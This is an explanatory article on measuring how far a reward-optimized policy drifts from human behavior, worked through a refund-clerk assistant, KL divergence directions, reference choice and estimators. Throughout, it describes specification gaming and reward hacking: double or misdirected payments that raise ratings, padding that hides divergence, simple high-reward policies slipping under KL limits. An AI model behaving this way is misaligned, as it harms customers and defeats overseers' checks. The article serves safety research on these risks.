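# How to measure how far an improved policy has moved from human behavior

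## What it means to measure distance from human behavior

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens, the words and word fragments that make up text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Developers often make such a policy in two stages. They train a model to predict what people do, so that sampling from it yields roughly human behavior, and then shift its probabilities toward behavior that earns a higher score. The second stage has to move the policy away from human behavior, since a policy that never departed from it could never do better than people do. How far the policy has moved depends on what one counts, because a large change in wording can leave what the policy does unchanged, while a small one can include an act that costs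 someone a month's rent.

### An assistant trained on refund clerks

Suppose a company employs clerks to handle refund requests, keeps the transcripts, and trains an assistant on them. A trajectory is one complete case, from the customer's first message to the closing of the ticket. It includes every token and action, along with what the assistant observes in between, such as the customer's replies and the results of account lookups. Say a case runs to about 1,000 tokens. The assistant is trained by imitation, so it learns to give high probability to whatever the clerks did next. The clerks' own distribution of behavior is the human reference from which we measure distance. The company can't observe the clerks' probabilities directly, so it uses the imitation model's probabilities instead, which don't match the clerks' exactly.

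The company wants every customer with a valid claim to get the right sum promptly, and nobody else to get anything. It can't measure this at the end of a chat, so it optimizes a proxy reward, a score that only approximates what people want. Suppose the proxy is a second model's prediction of the customer's satisfaction rating. Customers who have just read that their money is on its way tend to leave good ratings, and a score computed from the chat is the same whether the money went to the customer's account or someone else's.

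The tail event in this example is paying a refund into a stranger's account, which is rare but severe enough to matter. We assume that the clerks do it in one case in a million, a figure invented to keep the arithmetic simple. At a million cases a year, that is one such payment a year on average.

### One step of improvement

The improvement is a single step that starts from human behavior and moves a limited amount of probability toward higher-scoring actions. Three ways of doing this recur in the literature, and a choice between two actions illustrates them. Suppose the clerks open half of their cases by asking for the order number and the other half by apologizing, and that asking scores 1 and apologizing scores 0.

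One way is to reweight by the exponential of the score. If $h(y)$ is the human probability of a reply $y$ and $r(y)$ is its score, the improved policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto h(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where the positive number $\beta$ sets how gentle the step is. With $\beta = 1$, asking rises from 50% to 73% of cases. With $\beta = 0.25$ it rises to 98%.

Another is to draw $n$ replies from the reference and keep the one with the highest score, called best-of-n sampling. With two draws, the assistant apologizes only when both draws are apologies, so the probability of asking rises to 75%. With ten draws, it apologizes about once in a thousand cases. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two-outcome case to check the standard formula for how far best-of-n moves a policy.

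The remaining way is to sample at random from the top-scoring fraction of the reference's behavior. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named such a policy a quantilizer, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a pure maximizer. Sampling from the top half makes the assistant ask every time. A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction $q$ makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the reference.

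*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes a step from the many small updates it can contain. A one-step method estimates how well actions turn out under the policy that produced the data, runs that estimate to convergence, and improves the policy once. An iterative method then estimates the new policy's value and improves it again. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated robots, using only recorded data. On one dataset for a hopping robot, a single step scored 83.3, while several steps with the same regularizer scored 53.0 and a fully iterative version scored 54.2. They attribute the lower scores to the data containing few examples of what the new policy does, and to each round of optimization exploiting errors in the previous round's estimates.

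Current training also builds on the single step. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) bases its whole method on an improvement step from the policy that collected the data. When a developer repeats that step, each round starts from the policy that the previous round produced. A policy can then be close to the previous one but far from human behavior, so measuring its distance from people requires a fixed human reference.

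### Why anyone limits the step

Choosing the behavior with the highest score is risky because we have reason to trust the score only on behavior that people have shown, and a strong optimizer soon leaves that behavior. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects cases in which a system scored well without doing what its designers wanted. A system trained to play a boat-racing game drove in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve to walk instead grew tall legs and fell over, because falling moved them quickly. In Carey's own experiments, a simulated hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward leaned until it fell. A video pinball player learned to trap the ball between two bumpers.

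Value estimates come from data, and *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that they have larger errors for actions that appear less often in the data. Suppose three clerks once skipped the identity check and all three customers were delighted. The estimated value of skipping the check is then very high, but three cases are too few to make it reliable. An optimizer that takes the action with the highest estimate will tend to choose actions whose values are overestimated, and these are disproportionately the rare ones. To reduce this problem, the paper limits the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one.

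The same experiments show that limiting the distance from human behavior can also limit improvement. Carey compared quantilizers with unrestrained optimizers and with plain imitation of the human demonstrations. The quantilizers beat the optimizers on true performance in all three environments. Compared with plain imitation, the tightest quantilizer did substantially better on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. The restraint prevented the gaming, but most of the time it left little improvement. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found a related limitation when the recorded behavior was random. For one running robot, the best reported iterative result was 35.4, while their best single-step result was 6.9. The value of staying near a reference depends on how good the reference is, so a policy that stays close to the behavior of rude clerks will also be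 rude.

### KL divergence and its two directions

To limit the step one needs a number for its size, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

This measure is the average, over actions sampled from the first policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first policy's probability to the second's. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. One nat corresponds to a factor of $e$, about 2.7, in that ratio.

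Take the opening line again, with best-of-two sampling. The improved policy asks with probability 0.75 and apologizes with probability 0.25, and the clerks do each half the time. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{improved}, \text{human}) = 0.75 \ln \frac{0.75}{0.5} + 0.25 \ln \frac{0.25}{0.5} = 0.304 - 0.173 = 0.131 \text{ nats}.$$

The asking term is positive because the assistant now asks more than people do, and the apology term is negative because it apologizes less. The sum, the KL divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) interprets it in terms of an observer who watches the improved policy act and tries to tell which of the two policies is acting. The KL divergence is the amount of evidence for the right answer that the observer can expect to collect.

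KL divergence changes when its two arguments are swapped. For best-of-two the change is slight, with KL(human, improved) at 0.144 nats. For best-of-ten, KL(improved, human) is 0.69 nats and KL(human, improved) is 2.77. If the assistant samples from the top half and always asks, KL(improved, human) is still 0.69, the natural logarithm of two, but KL(human, improved) is infinite because people sometimes apologize and the assistant never does.

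Suppose instead that in one case in a thousand the assistant does something clerks have zero probability of doing. Then KL(improved, human) is infinite, but KL(human, improved) can be as low as 0.001 nats because it averages over what people do, and they never do the new thing.

So KL(improved, human) penalizes the improved policy for doing things people rarely do, and KL(human, improved) penalizes it for dropping things people do. Papers on language models usually call the first "reverse" KL and the second "forward" KL. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes that when a student model learns from a teacher, reverse KL takes no account of things the teacher does and the student never tries. For example, an assistant could stop apologizing altogether and the reverse KL would barely increase.

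KL(improved, human) is the direction to measure if the concern is strange new behavior, and most methods limit it. Cohen and colleagues base their safety argument on the fact that if an outcome is impossible under the reference policy, it is also impossible under any policy at a finite KL(improved, human) from the reference. This doesn't rule out the refund into a stranger's account. People make that refund once in a million cases, so a policy can make it more often while the divergence stays finite.

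*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also supports using the reverse direction. It tried both directions as the penalty when training a small language model on mathematics, and the reverse direction led to better test scores, probably because the forward direction kept the model's output more varied than mathematics requires. This result is not evidence about safety.

Imitation training, by contrast, works in the forward direction, making KL(human, model) small. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model would incur an infinite penalty if it gave zero probability to anything in its training data, so it spreads its probability widely, including over text that nobody wrote. The company's imitation model is therefore good at covering what clerks do but less reliable at excluding what they would never do.

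The exponential reweighting of the opening line turns out to be tied to KL(improved, human) exactly. It is the policy that maximizes

$$\text{expected score} - \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{improved}, \text{human}),$$

which means that no policy at the same KL divergence from the reference has a higher expected score. A developer can thus set the limit in either of two ways, by choosing $\beta$ or by fixing a maximum number of nats. The maximum is an improvement budget: the largest departure from the human reference that the developer allows.

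There is evidence that such a budget has a right size. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed reward model in place of human judgment and optimized against proxies of it. The fixed model's score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then fell beyond some point. In the model that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) present in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, the useful budget grows with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy. By that rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, increases the useful budget by only about six nats.

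Their experiments used both best-of-n, with up to 8,192 candidates, and exponential reweighting. Under both methods, the best true score grew about as slowly as they predicted. Picking the best of 8,192 replies moves a policy by at most about 8 nats, by the formula $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which Beirami and colleagues proved to be an upper bound. The judge was again a large reward model, so the result is about average scores assigned by another model, and such an average can keep rising while a one-in-a-million event becomes a hundred times more common.

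### Four things one could measure

KL divergence still requires a choice of outcomes. If the outcomes are next tokens, the result is the per-token KL, which measures how differently the assistant and a clerk would choose the next token at a given point in a case. Its average over the tokens of many cases is a small, convenient number.

If the outcomes are whole cases, the result is the trajectory KL, which measures how strongly a complete case, from greeting to payment, would indicate that the assistant handled it rather than a clerk. The trajectory KL equals the expected sum of the per-token values, so an average of 0.01 nats per token over a 1,000-token case comes to 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues set their limits on the trajectory KL, allowing their agent 10 nats for a whole conversation in some runs and 20 in others.

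Neither number depends on what the words mean. "Your refund is on its way" and "We've sent your money back" are different strings with the same meaning, while changing one digit of an account number barely changes the string but can identify a different account. A measure of behavior and meaning detects whether the assistant reaches different situations, takes different actions or tells customers different things, regardless of phrasing. One such measure compares occupancy measures, the share of time each policy spends in each situation and action. They show, for example, how often a case reaches the payment screen and what happens there.

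The last kind of measure counts one event instead of comparing whole distributions. The company's lawyers, for example, would want to know how often the assistant pays a refund into a stranger's account, compared with the human rate of one case in a million. At the human rate, a test of 10,000 cases would most likely contain no such payment.

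## Choosing the human reference

All of these measures compare the assistant with human behavior, but the company has only transcripts of that behavior. A transcript can show that a clerk asked for the order number, but not that she had a 60% chance of asking, and she couldn't report that figure herself. Counting can estimate the probabilities for a choice as simple as the opening line, but almost no 1,000-token case occurs twice, so counts would give nearly every possible case a probability of zero. KL(improved, human) requires the probability that a person would do whatever the improved policy did, including things no clerk has done. That probability has to come from a model, so any KL figure for the assistant measures its distance from a model of people.

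Theoretical work often assumes that the reference policy has already been chosen. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026), for example, treats it as known and allows it to come from behavioral cloning, another name for imitation training. For the company, most of the difficulty is in obtaining that policy.

### The candidates

The reference closest to the company's concerns is the behavior of a chosen group of people. Cohen and colleagues need these people only to avoid the particular outcomes the developer wants to prevent, not to be trustworthy in every respect. If the worry is misdirected payments, a brusque clerk who never misdirects one is an acceptable demonstrator. But a group of people provides no evidence about situations it hasn't met. If the records end before the company starts paying refunds in a second currency, they contain no human behavior to compare with for those refunds.

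The measured distance also depends on which people serve as the reference. Suppose the clerks as a whole skip the identity check in one case in 1,000, while the most careful twenty skip it in one case in 100,000. Considering only whether the check is skipped, an assistant that skips it in 1% of cases is 0.014 nats from the whole group and 0.059 nats from the careful clerks. Both numbers are correct, but the group average includes the habits of the worst clerks, so a limit on the distance from that average allows those habits to increase more than the same limit measured from the careful clerks.

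How carefully people act may also provide information that a record of their choices leaves out. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, argue that people become much more careful when a catastrophe is possible, as when the operator of a robot slows it down near a person. They tested whether inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain a person's behavior, could use this carefulness to tell catastrophic outcomes from merely undesirable ones. In their game, a player crossed a small grid with a cliff along one side. Moves sometimes went in a random direction, but the player could accept a penalty for a more reliable move. Without any signal of carefulness, a standard method greatly underestimated how bad it was to fall, even with 10,000 simulated runs. With the signal, ten runs by a human player were enough to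 capture the severity, though the estimates varied a lot.

The human player was one of the paper's authors, and the game explicitly penalized caution. I think this shows that carefulness can be informative, but it is weak evidence about how people behave at work.

 

A human reference for the refund assistant built only from chat text omits some of the care clerks take, such as stopping for a minute and reopening the account page before paying a refund. To capture this, the logs need to record pauses and page views as well as messages.

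The imitation model supplies the missing probabilities, but behavioral cloning trains it to keep KL(human, model) small only in the situations that people reached. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) explains that each mistake the model makes changes which situations come next, so it can end up in some it wasn't trained on. Its probabilities there are extrapolations, and the improved policy may reach those situations more often than the imitation model would.

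Training the model to make KL(model, human) small instead would suit the company better. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) works out how many demonstrations this takes when a student model learns from a teacher. In every setting it studies, the teacher reveals either its whole distribution over actions or the probability it gave to the observed action. A clerk can't provide either, though another language model could. Some of the guarantees also assume a limit on how much more probable any trajectory can be under the student than under the teacher, which the company can't check when the teachers are people.

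A pretrained language model, which has learned to predict a large body of general text, is easier to obtain. Cohen and colleagues used one, Mixtral, as the reference in their experiment. Such a model reflects everyone who wrote its training text, including novelists and advertisers, and few of those people have ever handled a refund. Fine-tuning on the clerks' transcripts brings the model closer to the clerks' behavior, but fine-tuning on customer ratings moves it away before the measurement starts.

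The previous release of the assistant is the most convenient reference, since the company already has its exact probabilities. But comparing against it leaves out all the movement that earlier releases made. If each release doubles the rate of misdirected payments, ten releases take it from one in a million to about one in a thousand, yet no comparison between neighboring releases shows more than a doubling. The previous release is still useful for showing what an update changed.

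### A noise floor from two halves of the data

People differ from one another, so even a perfect imitation of one group of clerks would be some distance from another group. The company should measure that distance first, by splitting the human data in two and comparing the halves. The result is a noise floor, the gap the measurement produces when both sides are human.

*Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) compared how much language models differ from people with how much people differ from each other when choosing the next word of a text. It used 2,687 openings of English text, each of which about 40 people had continued with one word. It measured difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Two halves of the human answers differed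 by 0.42 on average. GPT-2 differed from people by 0.64, and BLOOM, a much larger model, by 0.61. ChatGPT differed by 0.76 when prompted 40 separate times and by 0.82 when asked for 40 words at once.

Without the floor, 0.64 suggests that the model gets most of the probability wrong, but the excess over the floor is about 0.2. One way to interpret that excess is to replace some of GPT-2's distributions with human ones, and about 60% had to be replaced to reach the human level. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on passages from the same collection didn't close the gap, so unfamiliar text wasn't the whole explanation. These models date from 2019 to 2022 and the figures don't describe current systems, but the procedure still applies.

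The floor, which is the distance between two halves of the human data, can't be measured by taking the KL divergence between the raw halves, because it is infinite if the first half contains a reply that the second lacks. The company can instead train one imitation model on each half and measure the KL between the two models. The floor will include differences between clerks if each clerk's cases all go into the same half, but will mostly reflect limited data and the randomness of training if cases are split at random. Each half should be the same size as the samples in the real comparison, because smaller samples differ more by chance.

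If the two models differ by 3 nats per case, an improved policy 2 nats from the imitation model is no further from it than one half of the clerks appears to be from the other. The company can't subtract the floor from the policy's figure, because KL divergences don't combine that way. The floor is also informative only about ordinary behavior. With 100,000 cases in each half, most likely neither contains a misdirected payment, so the two models would give that event similar probabilities even though the data contain almost no evidence about it.

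### Close to the model, far from people

KL divergence, unlike distance on a map, does not obey the triangle inequality. If two towns are each within 5 kilometers of a third, they are within 10 kilometers of each other. But Cohen and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that the improved policy and the humans can both be arbitrarily close to the same model while KL(improved, human) is infinite.

In their coin example, the human coin never lands heads. The imitation coin (the model) lands heads, say, one time in 200, and the improved coin is identical to it. Then KL(human, model) is 0.005 nats and KL(improved, model) is zero, but KL(improved, human) is infinite because the improved coin sometimes lands heads and the human coin never does. Even without any optimization, a very good imitation can be infinitely far from people in the direction that matters for safety.

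Optimization makes the gap consequential. Suppose clerks never pay a customer twice for one claim. The imitation model gives a double payment a probability of 1 in 10,000 and is otherwise perfect, so KL(human, model) is only 0.0001 nats. Customers who receive double payments leave excellent ratings, and the optimizer raises the probability $p$ of paying twice as far as the budget allows. With a budget of 1 nat, the limit is the solution of

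$$p \ln \frac{p}{0.0001} + (1-p) \ln \frac{1-p}{0.9999} = 1,$$

which is about 0.155. The assistant can pay twice in 15.5% of cases and stay within 1 nat of the model, while its KL divergence from the clerks is infinite.

The KL is infinite only if the probability that clerks pay twice is exactly zero, which no number of transcripts can establish. If clerks paid twice in one case in a million, the same policy would be 1.7 nats from them, and the company would lose just as much money. So the harm doesn't require an infinite KL, and the finite figures of 1 and 1.7 nats are poor indicators of how wrong the model is about the clerks.

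### Simple behavior after an unprecedented event

More transcripts might correct a stray probability of 1 in 10,000, but the main theorem of Cohen and colleagues (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) describes a kind of error that more data barely reduces.

The theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator, which starts with many weighted hypotheses about how people choose their actions. It raises the weights of the hypotheses that predict well, and its own prediction is the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions. The hypotheses are all the programs that could compute such predictions. A program of length $\ell$ bits starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and Ray Solomonoff proposed it in the 1960s.

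Now suppose something happens for the first time, such as the first refund request in Welsh. Call the event $E$. Theorem 1 states that for any target score below the best achievable, some policy exceeds the target, by the imitator's own predictions of how the world responds, and from that moment on satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{improved}, \text{model}) < \big(K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d\big) \ln 2 \text{ nats}.$$

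Here $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its argument, $U$ is the score function, $u$ is the target score multiplied by the probability the imitator gave the history so far, and $d$ is a constant. (The theorem as printed divides by $\ln 2$, which gives a looser bound, but the last inequality in the proof supports the tighter one.) The bound has no term for how well the people behaved, how many transcripts the imitator saw, or how long the policy goes on acting.

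In the proof, each hypothesis about the clerks has a twin that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens, then predicts that the clerks will follow a high-scoring policy, which it finds by search. Writing the twin takes a fixed number of extra bits, $\Delta$, so it starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight. The ratio of their weights stays the same until $E$ happens, because their predictions match. Together, the twins therefore hold at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight when $E$ happens. This means the imitator gives every trajectory at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it, so the KL divergence can't exceed $\Delta \ln 2$.

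That last step limits the probability ratio on every trajectory, not just on average. A likelihood-ratio cap would therefore have the same weakness if the developer measured it against such a model instead of against people.

More data leaves fewer unprecedented events, but new ones that are simple to describe keep turning up. For example, the ten-millionth refund case is unprecedented when it arrives, and "case number 10,000,000" is a very short description. By Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as the logarithm of the amount of data, or even the logarithm of that logarithm. The KL budget that would exclude the high-scoring policy can rise no faster, so a developer who collects a thousand times more transcripts can barely loosen the limit.

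### How much depends on the ideal imitator

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and a neural network isn't an average over all programs. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their negative results. They argue that Solomonoff induction formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to worry about predictors as they become more careful and open-minded. They also fine-tuned a language model under a KL limit and found that it shifted to a simple behavior that people in the same role would rarely show. That experiment supports part of their argument but didn't test whether policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in general.

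The size of the bound also matters. The constant $d$ covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements, which the paper calls small. If all the terms together came to 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, far above a budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation, so the theorem wouldn't show that such a budget fails. The theorem is more worrying for a budget that grows with the amount of text. At 0.01 nats per token, a policy that imitated people at first would accumulate 693 unused nats after 69,300 tokens, or about 70 refund cases. The theorem assumes one long life in which the policy can accumulate its budget, which an assistant can't do if it starts each case with a fresh budget and no memory of earlier ones.

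*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) makes narrower assumptions about people and reaches a much more hopeful result. It proves that the trajectory KL between behavioral cloning and the expert shrinks at a rate of roughly $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, so ten times the data leaves about a tenth of the distance. The proof covers finite and linear decision problems and assumes a minimum probability to limit the KL. Clerks dealing with customers in open-ended text don't fit those conditions. Much of the difference between the two results comes from their assumptions, and neither result establishes how a real network will behave in situations missing from its training data.

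The harm also depends on the reward. If the company wanted the highest-scoring policy, reaching it with only a small measured change from the human reference would be good. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, which is plausible for customer ratings because paying everybody twice would raise them.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to replace the averaging imitator with a pessimistic one. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed this imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* to underestimate the probability of every action and to ask a person whenever its estimates sum to less than 1. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis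 gives it.

Suppose three hypotheses about the clerks remain. The first gives a 60% probability of approving a claim, 30% of refusing it and 10% of escalating it. The second gives 50, 40 and 10%, and the third gives 55, 25 and 20%. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest probability for each action, which is 50, 25 and 10%. These add up to 85%, and with the remaining 15% it hands the decision to a clerk.

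This imitator never gives an action more probability than the clerks do, provided the true hypothesis about the clerks is among those it keeps. The reference's probability is in the denominator of the KL divergence, so lowering it can only raise the divergence. Therefore, as Theorem 4 of Cohen and colleagues states, any policy within $b$ nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within $b$ nats of the clerks. In the double-payment example, the true hypothesis assigns zero probability to paying twice, so the imitator does too, and any policy that might pay twice exceeds every finite KL limit.

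The guarantee depends on conditions that a developer can't easily check. The true description has to be on the original list. If it is, it stays among the hypotheses kept with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its starting weight. If $w$ is one in a million, 99% confidence requires an $\alpha$ of at most one in a hundred million. The developer doesn't know $w$, so they can't tell how small $\alpha$ needs to be, and a smaller $\alpha$ keeps more hypotheses, which leads to more disagreement and more requests for help.

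Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator's requests for help become rarer over time, in the sense that the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. They illustrate the method with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, using about half a million hypotheses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or on about 4% of the steps where a client needed a recommendation, and no client left. With equal starting weights and the $\alpha$ they used, the proven limit on the sum is about $10^{50}$, which is far too weak to explain the good result in the simulation.

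They also prove that events that are unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator, but the bound tightens slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the event's rarity. Making an event a million times rarer among people adds only about 14 to that logarithm. The result applies to the imitator acting alone, before anyone optimizes it.

The main drawback of the pessimistic imitator is that it doesn't exist in usable form. Cohen and colleagues call a tractable approximation an open question. Several separately trained imitation models could replace the list of hypotheses, with the lowest of their probabilities as the reference. But where catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. If every model mistakenly gives an action a probability of 1 in 10,000, the lowest value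 is still 1 in 10,000. A pessimistic reference can also leave the assistant with no action it is allowed to take without a clerk, and it limits how far the assistant can surpass people.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong pressed that last point in response to Cohen and colleagues. One objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another argued that people can judge results beyond their own abilities, and might rightly reward a cure for malaria even if the steps toward it included things they would never have done. A third suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, to summaries of the output as well as to its tokens, since a strange policy with a low KL might still produce output with a strange summary. The commenter added that a penalty toward the true human distribution ought to do this automatically, but nobody has that distribution.

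*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) studies an agent that asks a mentor for help when a situation is unlike any it has met. The paper proves that both the agent's total shortfall from the mentor's reward and its number of questions grow more slowly than time, even when some mistakes are permanent. The agent doesn't need Bayesian weights over hypotheses, but it does need a measure of similarity between situations, and what it learns in one situation must carry over to similar ones. The bound on the shortfall grows as time to the power $(2n+1)/(2n+2)$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. With $n = 10$ the exponent is about 0.95, which is close to linear growth, and refund conversations vary in many more than ten ways. The result also concerns reward relative to the mentor's, so it doesn't give the company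 a reference distribution for measuring KL.

Another approach makes the score itself pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with an ordinary proxy reward, policies did much better with a KL penalty than without one. With a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic, policies did better without the penalty, and performed well despite a large KL divergence from the reference. If that holds more widely, a large distance from the reference need not mean bad behavior. The double payments show that a policy can also behave badly while staying close to the reference.

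## Measuring KL divergence per token and over whole trajectories

Once the company has an imitation model, it can compute how far the improved assistant has moved from it. The per-token KL and the trajectory KL come from the same log-probabilities, but the assistant can seem close to the imitation model by the first measure and far from it by the second, because the per-token figure looks tiny in almost any long conversation.

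### From tokens to whole cases

Write $\pi$ for the improved policy, $m$ for the imitation model and $c_t$ for the context of token $t$, meaning everything in the case before that token. The probability of a complete case is a product, with one factor for each token the assistant writes and one for each thing that comes back, such as a customer's reply. Customers respond to the message in front of them, whichever policy wrote it, so their factors are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio. Taking logarithms turns the rest into a sum over the assistant's $T$ tokens:

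$$\ln \frac{\pi(\text{case})}{m(\text{case})} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid c_t)}{m(y_t \mid c_t)}.$$

The trajectory KL is the average of this sum over cases that the improved policy produces. Take a single term, hold its context fixed, and average over the tokens the improved policy might write next. The result is the per-token KL in that context. Averaging over contexts as well gives the chain rule:

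$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{trajectory}}(\pi, m) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{cases from } \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid c_t),\, m(\cdot \mid c_t)\big)\right].$$

In their theory, Cohen and colleagues use a stricter version, which takes the largest divergence that any sequence of observations can produce instead of averaging over what the customer does. This would expose an assistant that behaves strangely with only one kind of customer. But the company can't search through everything a customer might type, so in practice it measures an average over its test customers.

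A KL divergence of 0.01 nats in one token is small, about what it takes to raise the probability of a choice from 50% to 57%. But over a 1,000-token refund case, it adds up to 10 nats, which gives an observer evidence favoring the policy that actually wrote the text by a factor of about 22,000.

Neither the trajectory KL nor its per-token average shows where the policy changed. One assistant might shift each of its 1,000 tokens by 0.01 nats, so that its phrasing is slightly warmer throughout. Another might match the imitation model at 999 tokens and differ at one, where it always skips an identity check that the imitation model skips once in 22,000 cases. Both have a trajectory KL of 10 nats and an average of 0.01 nats per token, so the company has to look at the per-token values to tell them apart.

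Padding can also lower the per-token average without bringing the policy closer to human behavior. Suppose the second assistant starts reciting the refund policy in every case, which adds 1,000 tokens that the imitation model predicts as well as the assistant does once the recital has begun. The average falls to about 0.005 nats per token, though the assistant still skips every check. Its trajectory KL rises slightly, because the imitation model wouldn't always have started the recital.

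The per-token figure also depends on how it is averaged. *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages over the tokens in each response first and then over responses. Suppose half of the refund cases run to 100 tokens and half to 1,900, and each has 5 nats of divergence. This method gives 0.026 nats per token, and multiplying that by the mean length of 1,000 tokens gives 26 nats per case instead of the correct 5. Dividing the total divergence by the total number of tokens gives 0.005 nats per token, which yields the correct 5 nats per case.

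Small per-token values also matter in training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, consider responses of 4,096 tokens in which no context has a divergence above 0.0001 nats, so the total is at most 0.41 nats. When a method trains on samples from an older policy, a classical bound limits the error in its estimate of the improvement. At these values the bound is 1,677, though the reward can't exceed 1. Li and colleagues derive much tighter bounds, but in the same example, with a trajectory KL of 0.01 nats, the best of them is still above 4. So a per-token divergence that looks negligible can be too large for the theory to guarantee any improvement.

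### Estimating the total from samples

The company can't sum over all possible cases, so it estimates the trajectory KL from a sample. It has the improved assistant handle, say, 400 cases with test customers and keeps the transcripts. It then runs both models over each transcript, records the log-probability each gives to every token the assistant wrote, and subtracts. The sum of the differences over a case is that case's log ratio, and the average over the 400 cases is the estimate. The customers' words serve as context but aren't included in the sum.

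This estimate is unbiased but noisy. When a change is small, the variance of a token's log ratio is about twice its KL. A case with 10 nats spread evenly over its tokens therefore has a standard deviation of about 4.5 nats, and averaging 400 such cases gives a standard error of roughly 0.2 nats.

Software details can distort the measured KL. Deployed models often discard the least likely tokens before sampling, in which case the company should score the assistant with the probabilities it samples from. If the company applies the same truncation to the imitation model, some of the assistant's tokens may get a reference probability of zero, which makes the KL infinite. Both models should also run on the same software. According to Li and colleagues, programs built to generate text quickly and programs used for training can compute different probabilities from the same weights. In models that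 route each token to a few specialist subnetworks, a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks are used. In their example, one token has a probability of 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other, which would add 6.8 nats to the measurement even if the policy hadn't changed.

The plain log ratio has the odd property that it can be negative for a single token, although KL divergence never is. A popular alternative, which John Schulman proposed in a blog post, adds a correction:

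$$k_3 = \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{m(y)} + \frac{m(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1.$$

This quantity is never negative. The added term averages zero as long as the improved policy gives some probability to everything the reference does, so it doesn't change the mean, and it usually cancels some of the noise. A third option, half the square of the log ratio, is even less noisy but biased. If the vocabulary is small enough, one can also compute the exact KL at each context by summing over every possible next token.

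The clerks' opening line shows how these compare when best-of-two sampling raises asking from 50% to 75%.

| Estimator | Value if the assistant asks | Value if it apologizes | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log ratio | 0.405 | −0.693 | 0.131 | 0.476 |
| $k_3$ | 0.072 | 0.307 | 0.131 | 0.102 |
| Half the squared log ratio | 0.082 | 0.240 | 0.122 | 0.068 |
| Full vocabulary | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0 |

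In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) found the same pattern in simulations with 100 possible outcomes. With few samples, the squared estimator had a smaller error than the plain one, but with many samples its bias dominated and its error was larger. The $k_3$ estimator generally beat the plain one.

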